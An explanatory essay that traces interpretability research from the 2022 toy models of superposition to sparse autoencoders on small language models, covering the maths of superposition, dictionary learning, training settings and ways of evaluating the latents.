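# From toy models of superposition to dictionaries with millions of features: the share of ideas, engineering and scale

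## Superposition, sparse autoencoders and the toy models of 2022

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to try to split that activity into parts a person can understand. Between September 2022 and June 2024, researchers went from studying toy networks with a handful of made-up features to training sparse autoencoders with millions of units on large language models. Anthropic trained one with 34 million units on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. How much of that progress came from new ideas, and how much from training fixes, computing power and infrastructure?

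A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, that list passes through a stack of layers. Attention blocks carry information from one token's position to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks process each position separately. Every block reads from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its result back to it. Activations are the numbers at any of these points while the model processes a text. A neuron is a single unit of an MLP block. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function, in the simplest case the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

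Some neurons come close to standing for one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A person could read the model's state off its neurons if each stood for one thing, but can learn very little about what the model is doing from the activity of a neuron like this one.

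Work on sparse autoencoders is based on the idea of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French, and researchers usually assume that a network represents it as a direction in its activations. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are their directions. A space with 1,000 dimensions can contain at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with the dimension, so a network can represent far more features if their directions overlap a little. This overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it appears slightly active too.

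Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which two features are stored on two neurons, one each, and the whole arrangement is then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular, so they don't overlap. The residual stream can be rotated in the same way without changing what the model computes, provided the surrounding weights undo the rotation, so its individual coordinates have no special status. MLP neurons do, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which gives some reason to expect features to line up with individual neurons.

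### The toy model

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so nobody can check directly how it stores them. At Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, got round this by inventing the features and training networks small enough to inspect completely. The input is a list x of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

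h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that feature i receives in the m-dimensional space. The same matrix, transposed, reads the features back out, and b holds one learned offset, or bias, per feature. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by an importance Iᵢ that stands in for how much a real network would gain from representing it:

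L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU the result is dull. The network gives the m most important features a perpendicular direction each and drops the rest, however sparse the data. Elhage and colleagues explain why by adapting an older result on linear networks, which says that training effectively minimises

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The left-hand sum shrinks as more features get a direction of full length. The right-hand sum grows whenever two directions overlap, with either sign, and in a linear network this cost always cancels the gain from squeezing in an extra feature. Putting the ReLU back changes the sums. For an input with a single feature active at full strength, the loss becomes

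Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

Overlap now adds reconstruction error only where Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ is positive. Negative overlap adds none, and neither does a small positive overlap once a negative bias outweighs it. This holds for inputs with one active feature, which make up a larger share of non-empty inputs as the data gets sparser.

A network with five features of differing importance and two dimensions is enough to show the effect. When the features are always active, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and leaves out the other three. At 80% sparsity it represents four, in two antipodal pairs (the two features in each pair point in opposite directions), and leaves out the fifth. At 90% it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

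If the pentagon is regular and its directions have length 1, each feature has two neighbours at 72° and two more distant features at 144°. The cosines of these angles are 0.31 and −0.81, so when feature 1 alone is active at full strength, the readings for features 1 to 5 are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 cancels the two readings of 0.31, and the ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. The bias also lowers feature 1's reading to 0.69, and the trained networks made up for this by lengthening their directions.

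The same arithmetic gives the output for other combinations, again with directions of length 1, a bias of −0.31 and every active feature at full strength:

| Active features | Readings for features 1 to 5 before bias and ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (72° apart) | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1.00, 1.00, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (144° apart) | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |
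| All five | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When features 1 and 3 are active together, the network recovers neither and outputs feature 2, which is absent. When all five are active, the directions cancel and the result is the same as for an empty input. Whether such failures matter depends on how often they happen. At 80% sparsity, 26% of inputs have two or more active features; at 90%, 8% do. The table also helps explain another observation by Elhage and colleagues. When they made some features occur together, the networks placed those features at right angles if there was room and side by side if there was not, whereas features that never occurred together ended up opposite each other.

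Larger toy models gave similar pictures, with some unexpected regularity. Elhage and colleagues defined the share of a dimension that a feature occupies as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature with a direction to itself scores 1, a member of an antipodal pair 1/2, a corner of the pentagon 2/5. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions one might expect a smear of values. Instead the features bunched at a few fractions, each belonging to a definite shape, among them 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/3 for triangles. The changes from one arrangement to another were abrupt. In the smallest case, two features and one dimension, the less favoured feature went sharply from being ignored to sharing the dimension as sparsity rose. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI repeated parts of the work before publication; one of the two at OpenAI, Jeffrey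 Wu, was later an author of the paper on GPT-4's sparse autoencoders.

Networks compute with features as well as store them, so Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. If features don't share neurons, each absolute value takes two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. With dense data, each neuron served a single feature. With very sparse data, every neuron became highly polysemantic, and the networks computed approximate answers for more features than they had neurons. At intermediate sparsity, the networks had both single-feature and polysemantic neurons, much as real models do.

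In 2022 it was unclear how much of this carries over to language models. "Toy Models of Superposition" described the basic phenomenon as likely to generalise, but expressed much less confidence about the polygons, which it suggested might be partly a quirk of the set-up. That seems right, since the toy model proves that ordinary training can produce superposition and explains when it is useful, but can't show that superposition makes a given neuron in GPT-4 polysemantic.

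### Why only a few features can be active

Many features can be read out of an activation vector with far fewer dimensions if nearly all of the features are zero. The problem is like solving for 10,000 unknowns from 1,000 equations, a system with infinitely many solutions. But few of those solutions use only a small number of features, and under suitable conditions only one does. Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies those conditions.

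How features are decoded matters as much as how many are active. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features stored in one dimension, pointing in opposite directions, each present with probability p. The stored number is the first feature minus the second. A ReLU decoder recovers the first feature from a positive number and the second from a negative one, and it goes wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability p². As p shrinks, this decoder explains nearly all the variation in each feature, while the best linear decoder never explains more than half, however rare the features are.

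In general, suppose that k out of d possible features are active at once. Shi and colleagues collect the known results on how many dimensions are needed. A single linear map that reads out every combination with small error needs a number of dimensions that grows roughly as k². A decoder that solves a new optimisation problem for each input can work with a number proportional to k log(d/k), if the directions are suitably arranged. The total number of features therefore enters only through a logarithm, but k has to stay small.

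If each feature is active a fixed fraction of the time, k rises with d. Elhage and colleagues show that the number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, with a ratio that depends on how rare the features are. Ignoring an unknown constant, their bound allows about 22 features per dimension if each is active 1% of the time, and about 145 if each is active 0.1% of the time. Many features of language are rarer than that, which is one reason to expect a full list for a large model to be very long.

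### Models without superposition

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to deal with superposition. The first was to build models without it. The second was to take an ordinary model and, after training, find an overcomplete basis for its activations, meaning a set of more directions than there are dimensions. The third was to combine the two, changing the model just enough to make that basis easier to find.

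Building models without superposition was the cleanest option, since the neurons would then be the features. In the toy model, penalizing the size of the hidden activations easily removes superposition but raises the loss. *Toy Models of Superposition* predicted that the increase in loss would be large in a language model, because so many useful features are rare. For example, language models know about people of modest fame, who presumably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens. Without superposition, a network would need a separate neuron for each such person, and therefore an enormous number of neurons.

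The first results were still encouraging. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained a network with 1,024 neurons to recover 512 features from a random projection of them into 64 numbers. About eight features were active at a time. Depending on the learning rate, the neurons ended up mostly monosemantic or mostly polysemantic, with the same loss. In the run with the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one neuron to themselves. Monosemantic neurons had negative biases, so they started every bias near −1, which reliably steered training to mostly monosemantic solutions. In this task, a network with enough neurons could be made mostly monosemantic without performing worse.

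Bricken and colleagues report that the equal losses disappeared on more realistic tasks. SoLU, an activation function that Anthropic had designed to align features with neurons, also disappointed, as it seems to have made some neurons easier to interpret and others harder. In the decisive experiments, Brian Chen, a core contributor to *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained models so sparse that typically only one neuron was active at a time. This rules out superposition, because active directions cannot overlap when there is only one, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

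Chen's counterexample shows why, using only one neuron. Suppose the data contain four features, A, B, C and D, which are equally common and never present together, and each determines a different next token. The neuron is either on or off, and the model predicts the next token only from the neuron's state. The loss is cross-entropy, the same loss used to train language models. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

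If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the correct token with certainty a quarter of the time, with a loss of zero. The rest of the time it must assign equal probability to three tokens, with a loss of ln 3. The average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, its output always identifies the pair, and the model assigns equal probability to two tokens. The loss is then ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron does better. An on-off signal carries the most information when it splits the cases evenly, and a neuron reserved for one rare feature is about as far from an even split as possible.

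The result depends on the loss function. When scored by squared error between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, the same two neurons both have a loss of exactly ½. Jermyn and colleagues had trained on squared error, which may partly explain why they found clean and messy solutions with equal loss. Bricken and colleagues concluded more generally that training on cross-entropy favours representing many features ambiguously over representing a few cleanly, and that no change of architecture would produce a fully monosemantic language model.

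The example doesn't support that last step, because it has fewer neurons than features. With four neurons, the model could dedicate one to each feature and reach a loss of zero. The argument rules out monosemantic neurons only when the width is fixed and too small. Greater width takes more computing power, which later attempts have been willing to use. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, in the sparsest models all but about one in a thousand. Each neuron then connects to only a few others. On 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the part of the network that performed the task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same loss. But the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times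 the computing power of ordinary ones of equal ability, and the team has had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some neurons also remain polysemantic, which the team suggests much greater width might fix.

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) describe a cheaper design in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. Before each MLP block, their model has to express its activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large fixed set. The model computes these directions from a formula instead of learning and storing them, so the set can be large without requiring much more computation or memory. The researchers trained versions with 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and estimate that the larger one costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as an ordinary transformer of similar ability. On several tests of interpretability, it matched or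 beat an ordinary model with a sparse autoencoder attached. Research on building interpretable models is therefore still active, and the 2023 verdict of "fundamentally non-viable" was too strong for small models. For the largest models, a tenfold training cost is prohibitive, and a new architecture doesn't help anyone understand a model that already exists.

### Dictionary learning and the sparse autoencoder

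Finding the directions after training doesn't affect the model's performance, but Elhage and colleagues listed three ways it makes the work harder. Nobody knows in advance how many features to look for, nothing in the model's own training pushes the features apart, and the problem is huge. For a large model, they pictured breaking down a table of activations, with millions of neurons along one side and billions of tokens along the other, into perhaps a thousand times as many directions as there are neurons. They called this a major engineering challenge, different in kind from the distributed training that AI laboratories were set up for.

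The mathematical problem itself was old. Dictionary learning takes a large collection of vectors and looks for a set of directions, the dictionary, such that each vector is approximately the sum of a few of them; under the name of sparse coding it goes back to research on vision in the 1990s. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that does this approximately. Given an activation vector x, it computes

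f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The top line is the encoder, which produces a list f with one entry for each latent, or unit of the autoencoder. Most entries should be zero. The bottom line is the decoder, which multiplies each active latent's direction by its activation and adds up the results to give x̂, a copy of x. Each latent therefore has two directions, a row of W_enc that determines its activation and a column of W_dec that it adds to the output. The autoencoder is meant to undo what happens in the toy model, where many features share a few dimensions.

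Training minimises, on average over a large set of activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the activations and their copy. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a constant λ, which pushes most latent activations to zero. Bricken and colleagues fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, halving the latent activations and doubling the lengths of the directions would halve the penalty and leave the copy unchanged. The four-feature argument against monosemantic neurons gives no reason to expect polysemantic latents, because it relies on cross-entropy and the reconstruction error here is squared error.

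Classical dictionary learning methods are more powerful than sparse autoencoders. For each vector, they search step by step for the best sparse combination, rather than computing the latents' activations in one pass. Anthropic's researchers tried some of these methods, along with sparse autoencoders, on toy problems and small image models. Bricken and colleagues give several reasons for dropping the classical methods. These methods had serious trouble with overfitting, or fitting peculiarities of the sample. Sparse autoencoders also handle very large datasets easily, which the team thought essential for a model with wide knowledge.

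Their remaining reason is the most interesting, though it is more a worry than a finding. An iterative method might be "too strong" and extract features that are mathematically present in the activations but that the network itself cannot read. Exact recovery of a sparse vector is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in every case, and a transformer layer is certainly not doing that. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is one linear map followed by a ReLU, much like the first half of an MLP block, so the next layer can probably detect whatever the encoder can. The theory that Shi and colleagues review gives the worry some support, because optimisation can succeed with fewer dimensions than a single linear map needs. The argument doesn't establish whether classical methods would have found such unusable features in a language model. In any case, choosing the weaker method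 turned dictionary learning into the training of a wide, shallow neural network, which AI laboratories know how to scale up.

Dictionary size, L0 and reconstruction error describe every later sparse autoencoder. The dictionary size is the number of latents. Dividing it by the number of dimensions in x gives the expansion factor, so 4,096 latents for 512-dimensional activations give a factor of 8. The dictionary size can overstate how many latents are in use, because some become dead, meaning that they stop activating during training. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Raising λ lowers L0 but increases the reconstruction error. An autoencoder with no active latents would have the lowest possible L0, but its reconstruction would be useless. Reconstruction error therefore means little unless a paper also reports L0.

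Downstream loss measures how much the autoencoder's error affects the language model's predictions. Researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace its real activations at the chosen point with the autoencoder's copy, and measure how well the model then predicts the next token. They often express the result as a percentage. If the intact model has a loss of 3.0, deleting the MLP block's output raises it to 5.0, and using the copy gives 3.1, then the copy has recovered 1.9 of the 2.0 difference, or 95%. Bricken and colleagues warn that such percentages make the autoencoder look better than it is, because a model with a whole block deleted is an especially poor baseline. None of these numbers measures whether a person can understand the latents. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single score that would, and tried one based on the total information in the autoencoder and its output, but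 it sometimes favoured autoencoders with hundreds of active latents per token over sparser ones. They went back to reading the latents by hand, alongside the numbers.

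## The first sparse autoencoders on known answers and small language models

Every part of the sparse autoencoder existed before 2022, in work with other aims. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tried to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular places and angles. Their algorithm described each small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of 192 learned patterns, choosing patterns and weights to minimise the squared error plus a penalty on the weights. They tried several penalties, including L1. The learned patterns resembled the edges that the cells respond to. When they ran the algorithm on artificial images they had composed from known patterns, it recovered those patterns.

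This algorithm had to search step by step for the best weights for each patch. In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues (2006) trained a linear encoder to predict the sparse code, along with a linear decoder. They too worked with image patches, and they used what they learned to initialise the first layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, aiming to improve image classification rather than to explain how a classifier works.

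Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied the older, iterative kind of dictionary learning to a transformer. They learned a single dictionary for all 12 layers of BERT, a language model from 2018, and read the texts that activated each direction most strongly. One direction picked out the word "left" when it was a verb. Using only this direction's activation at layer 4, a classifier separated the verb from other uses with an F1 score of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. But Yun and colleagues measured only a few chosen directions this way, so their results don't show how much of the dictionary makes sense. They also didn't test whether BERT uses any of these directions. The method was slow, taking up to 1,000 solver steps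 for every batch of 200 vectors.

### Recovering features from artificial data

In December 2022, three months after *Toy Models of Superposition*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI company Conjecture published an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They wanted to know whether a plain sparse autoencoder could recover features from superposition when the true features were known. The answer was not obvious, because an autoencoder might reach a low loss with directions quite unlike the true ones.

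The researchers drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as the true features. Each data point was a sum of five of these features on average, with strengths drawn at random between 0 and 1, and they gave the autoencoder only these sums. To make the data more like a real network's activations, they made some features much more common than others and made some tend to occur together.

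To score the result, they compared the directions of the autoencoder's decoder with the true ones. The cosine similarity of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For each true feature F_g, the score takes the most similar learned direction D_j, and then averages over all G true features:

MMCS = (1/G) Σ_g max_j cos(F_g, D_j)

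The letters stand for mean maximum cosine similarity. Suppose there are three true features in two dimensions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), and an autoencoder has learned the directions (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The similarities are:

| True feature | Latent 1 (0.8, 0.6) | Latent 2 (0, 1) | Latent 3 (−0.6, −0.8) | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
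| (0, 1) | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.80 | 1.00 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.96 | −0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The score is (0.80 + 1.00 + 1.00)/3, or about 0.93. If latent 1 were missing, the best match for (1, 0) would score 0 and the average would fall to 0.67. Extra latents can never lower the score, so a dictionary full of duplicates and junk can still score 1 if it contains every true feature. In 256 dimensions, 512 random directions would score only about 0.19.

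The autoencoders recovered the true features almost completely when the L1 penalty was about right. With as many latents as true features, any coefficient between about 0.03 and 0.3 worked. Dictionaries up to eight times that size worked nearly as well but needed larger coefficients. At least for data of this kind, an elaborate sparse coding algorithm was unnecessary. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) soon confirmed the result with public code, because the original code was proprietary, and mentions further replications by Adam Shai and by Trenton Bricken of Anthropic.

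### Choosing the settings without the answers

No list of true features exists for a language model, so researchers can't use the score to choose the dictionary size and penalty. They can't rely on reconstruction error either, because with too weak a penalty the autoencoder reconstructs its input well while learning the wrong directions. Sharkey and colleagues therefore looked for other signs that coincided with good recovery on the artificial data.

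One was the appearance of dead latents. Latents almost never died while the dictionary was no larger than the number of true features, but some did when the dictionary or the penalty grew too large. Another was a plateau in the losses. The reconstruction error stayed roughly flat over the range of good penalties and then jumped. They also used the same similarity score to compare dictionaries of different sizes. Two dictionaries that have both found the true features must agree, but a dictionary that is too small has to learn mixtures of features and will match a larger one less well.

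They then trained autoencoders on the 1,024-dimensional MLP activations of their own six-layer language model, which had 31 million parameters. Hardly any of the expected signs appeared. No latents died, even in the largest dictionary, which had 102,400 latents. The losses had no clear plateau, and the agreement between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4. Random directions would reach only about 0.14 in a comparison of this size, so the dictionaries probably had something in common, but they were far from having found the same features.

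If the absence of dead latents meant that the largest dictionary was still too small, this very small model had more than 100,000 features in one layer. The report drew that conclusion very tentatively, and warned that, if it was right, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training them. Sharkey later regretted publishing the number, which many readers had taken too seriously, and suspected that the autoencoders had not been trained for long enough.

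The loss was also flawed because it divided the L1 penalty by the number of latents. With the same coefficient, a unit of activation was penalized 200 times less in the dictionary of 102,400 latents than it would have been in one of 512. This made good settings harder to find and may partly explain why no latents died.

The follow-up supports the idea that training was the problem. *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* (2023), by the same three researchers, used a very small model with 64-dimensional MLP activations, and the results looked much more like those from artificial data. The researchers estimated that the layer had 512 to 1,024 features, roughly 600 of them easy to label. Their slides, *Minor sparse coding update*, list a random sample of 31 latents. One responds to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", and another to Greek letters. The researchers marked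 six as polysemantic or possibly so, and a few of the others also look mixed, such as one that responds to the word "parking" and the token "Im".

Anthropic's researchers were already working on very similar autoencoders when the interim report came out. Sharkey later guessed that the report, which showed the basic method working, had brought this line of research forward by 0.1 to 4 months. Such a small speed-up suggests that the next idea was fairly easy to find once *Toy Models of Superposition* was out.

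### Sparse autoencoders on Pythia

Sharkey supervised the next project, in which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues moved to language models that others had built and released. Their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), mainly studies the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two models from the research group EleutherAI. The smaller has 70 million parameters and a residual stream of 512 dimensions, and the larger has 410 million parameters and 1,024 dimensions. The paper has five authors, and according to the team's own summary, *Sparse autoencoders find highly interpretable directions* (2023), the work took three main researchers four months. The cloud company CoreWeave provided the computing power through EleutherAI, and OpenAI gave credits for using its models.

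Their autoencoder was slightly simpler than the standard one:

x̂ = Mᵀ ReLU(Mx + b)

The encoder and decoder share the matrix M, so each latent detects and writes back the same direction. Sharing halves the memory needed and makes it clear which direction belongs to each latent. Anthropic's team chose separate matrices. The expansion factors ranged from 0.5 to 8, or 256 to 4,096 latents for the smaller model.

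Each autoencoder trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors in less than an hour on a single A40 graphics card. Yun and colleagues had used about 40 million vectors and needed two days on an older card. The newer hardware must explain some of the difference, but the one-pass encoder also saves a lot of computation.

#### Scoring the latents

Reading latents by hand is slow and subjective, so Cunningham and colleagues used automated interpretability, a method that OpenAI had developed for neurons. GPT-4 reads five pieces of text that strongly activate a latent and describes what they have in common. GPT-3.5 then uses this description to predict the latent's activation on every token of ten other pieces, five that activate it strongly and five picked at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11,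 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The highest-scoring latent was described as "the number '5'", with some weaker activation on names, and the lowest-scoring one had the vague description "actions performed by a subject or object".

Cunningham and colleagues compared the latents with the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, and directions from two standard statistical methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions whose activations are distributed as differently from a bell curve as possible. The team scored 150 directions for each method in each layer. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the latents scored much higher than the alternatives, but by layer 4 ICA scored about as well, and in the final layer the latents scored only slightly higher than the alternatives. This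 may reflect a weakness of the scoring, because latents near the output are often easiest to explain by the word they predict, which GPT-4 couldn't see.

The comparison with ICA wasn't quite fair, because ICA had 10 to 50 times less data for lack of fast software. Latents may also have a built-in advantage. Their biases are nearly always negative, so weak and noisy signals don't activate them, while a PCA direction is active about half the time. Cunningham and colleagues checked this by letting only the strongest few PCA and ICA directions be active on each token, and found that the advantage explained little of the gap.

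The score can be misleading. Two months earlier, *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* (2023) had reported that latents in the residual stream scored no better overall than the stream's raw coordinates, even though they scored better on strongly activating texts and on random texts separately. Some coordinates are high throughout any passage full of numbers. A description such as "numeric values" then predicts which passages have high activations, which is enough to produce a good correlation even if the description doesn't explain the differences between tokens within a passage.

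A good score also doesn't prove that the model learned the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual quality measures are broadly similar for trained transformers and for ones with random weights. The scores in the 2023 paper are good evidence that sparse autoencoders find describable directions. But they are weak evidence that there are more features than dimensions, because they were about the same for all dictionary sizes, including dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions.

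Cost was one reason for scoring so few latents. EleutherAI later estimated that methods of this generation would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million latents, or 13 cents each. At that price, 150 latents cost about $20, which becomes expensive when repeated for every layer, method and setting.

#### Changing one name

To test whether the model uses the latents, the team turned to a task that others had already studied. Given a text like "Anna and Tom went out. Anna handed a book to", the model should continue with "Tom". If a few latents carry the name, then changing only those latents should make the model continue the same text with another name, such as "Vera".

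The researchers ran the model on the Vera sentence and saved the latents' activations c̄. They then ran it on the Tom sentence, where the activations are c, and edited the residual stream at one layer:

x′ = x + Σⱼ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ

The sum runs over the chosen latents, and fⱼ is the direction of latent j. An existing algorithm for finding circuits ranked the latents by how much each helped, and the team measured how close the edited model's predictions came to those for the Vera sentence. In Pythia-410M, editing latents took fewer and smaller changes to get equally close than editing PCA directions. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage, so sparsity seems to concentrate the name in a few latents.

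PCA still had the advantage that editing all its directions replaces x completely, so the predictions match exactly. When latents are edited instead, whatever the autoencoder fails to copy stays as it was in the Tom sentence, so the match is never perfect. Sparser dictionaries leave more of x unchanged. The test also covers only one simple behaviour. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) later took this kind of testing further by comparing autoencoders on specific tasks with dictionaries computed from the concepts known to matter for those tasks.

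#### What the dictionaries missed

The team concluded that its autoencoder had not found all the features. Replacing the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose from 3.22 to 3.69, a large increase from changing one layer. In preliminary work on GPT-2, the team reduced the increase in perplexity to 2.6 by also training the autoencoder to preserve the model's predictions.

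Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately, but no size stood out as a natural stopping point. As the sparsity penalty changed, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, without the bend one might expect if there were a uniquely correct set of features. Real activations may not have such a set, although the artificial data was built from one.

Dead latents were a bigger problem in the MLP layers. In the residual stream, dictionaries could grow to at least four times the number of dimensions before latents began to die. In the MLP layers, a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons sometimes had fewer than half active enough to score, which left fewer such latents than neurons. Using separate encoder and decoder matrices kept more of them active. Cunningham and colleagues also planned to restart dead latents during training, but hadn't yet done so. *Comparing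 Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023), by a member of Cunningham's team, notes that Anthropic's team did restart them, and that it trained on 8 billion tokens, while Cunningham's team had used about 10 million.

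## The one-layer transformer of 2023

Cunningham's team had moved to larger language models and trained each autoencoder briefly. At Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues instead used a small model and trained their autoencoders for longer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023). Their transformer has one layer, with an attention block, an MLP block of 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, choosing this public text collection over Anthropic's internal data so that others could repeat the experiments.

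"Towards Monosemanticity" used a single-layer model for practical reasons. A very small model probably has fewer features than a large one, so a small dictionary might cover most of them. Training a small dictionary also takes little compute, so the researchers could repeat it with different settings. The output of the only MLP block feeds almost directly into the model's predictions, so they could also calculate which next tokens a latent makes more likely, which is much harder when further layers follow.

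The training data for "Towards Monosemanticity" came from running the model on 40 million passages and saving the MLP activations for 250 tokens from each. Each autoencoder trained on just over 8 billion of these vectors. The dictionaries ranged from 512 latents to 131,072, or 256 times the number of neurons. The detailed analysis covers a dictionary with 4,096 latents, which has about 4.2 million weights, 32 times as many as the MLP block whose activations it decomposes. The largest dictionary has 134 million weights.

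More data made the latents look sharper and easier to interpret, though the team judged this by eye. A likely reason is that more data contains more examples of rare features. A feature present in one token in a million appears about 8,000 times in 8 billion tokens, but ten times in the 10 million that Cunningham's team used.

### The search for a quality score

Trying many settings only helps if there is some way to tell which dictionary is best. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) proposed defining features as the simplest factorisation of the activations. The activation vectors form a table A, written as A = SD, where S holds the latent activations and D is the dictionary. The team then estimated how much information it takes to write down S and D by fitting a probability distribution to their entries and adding up −log p over all of them. Zeros are common and so take little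 information to record. Sparser activations therefore take less information, while a larger dictionary takes more, so the best dictionary would balance sparsity against size.

This worked well on artificial data. The researchers projected sparse vectors into 32 dimensions, ran a classical dictionary learning method with different dictionary sizes and penalties, and plotted reconstruction error against total information. The curve "bounced" where the dictionary size equalled the true number of features, and the similarity score from Sharkey's report was also highest there. A bounce in real data would have been good evidence that a definite set of features exists.

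The right dictionary size was harder to identify in real networks. Before turning to language models, the team had tried networks with 16 to 64 neurons per layer that classify handwritten digits. The January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that many latents corresponded to one way of drawing a particular digit, but the reconstruction error had no elbow to mark the right dictionary size. Low error required either many active latents per image or about as many latents as there were images, and a dictionary with one latent per image has memorised the data. On the language model, total information was not a reliable guide to dictionary size either.

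The team read latents by hand, tracked the usual measures of sparsity and error, kept testing on toy models with known answers, and plotted how often each latent was active. Almost all latents in the more active group made sense and almost none of the rarest did, so the team looked for settings that put more latents in the more active group and also found rarer ones within it. They also used a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, to debug runs, because it appeared so consistently that its absence suggested a fault.

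This was slow and partly subjective. By the April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, the team had switched to the training loss, a simpler measure. They generally favored any change that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, though they acknowledged that it is not what they ultimately care about. The switch turned an open-ended question about good features into an ordinary machine learning problem, which they could work on by trying many small changes and keeping those that lowered the loss.

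### The training recipe

In May 2023, Anthropic described sparse autoencoders as more fragile than classical dictionary learning and more sensitive to their settings, which it considered a serious drawback. The recipe in *Towards Monosemanticity* later made them reliable enough to use.

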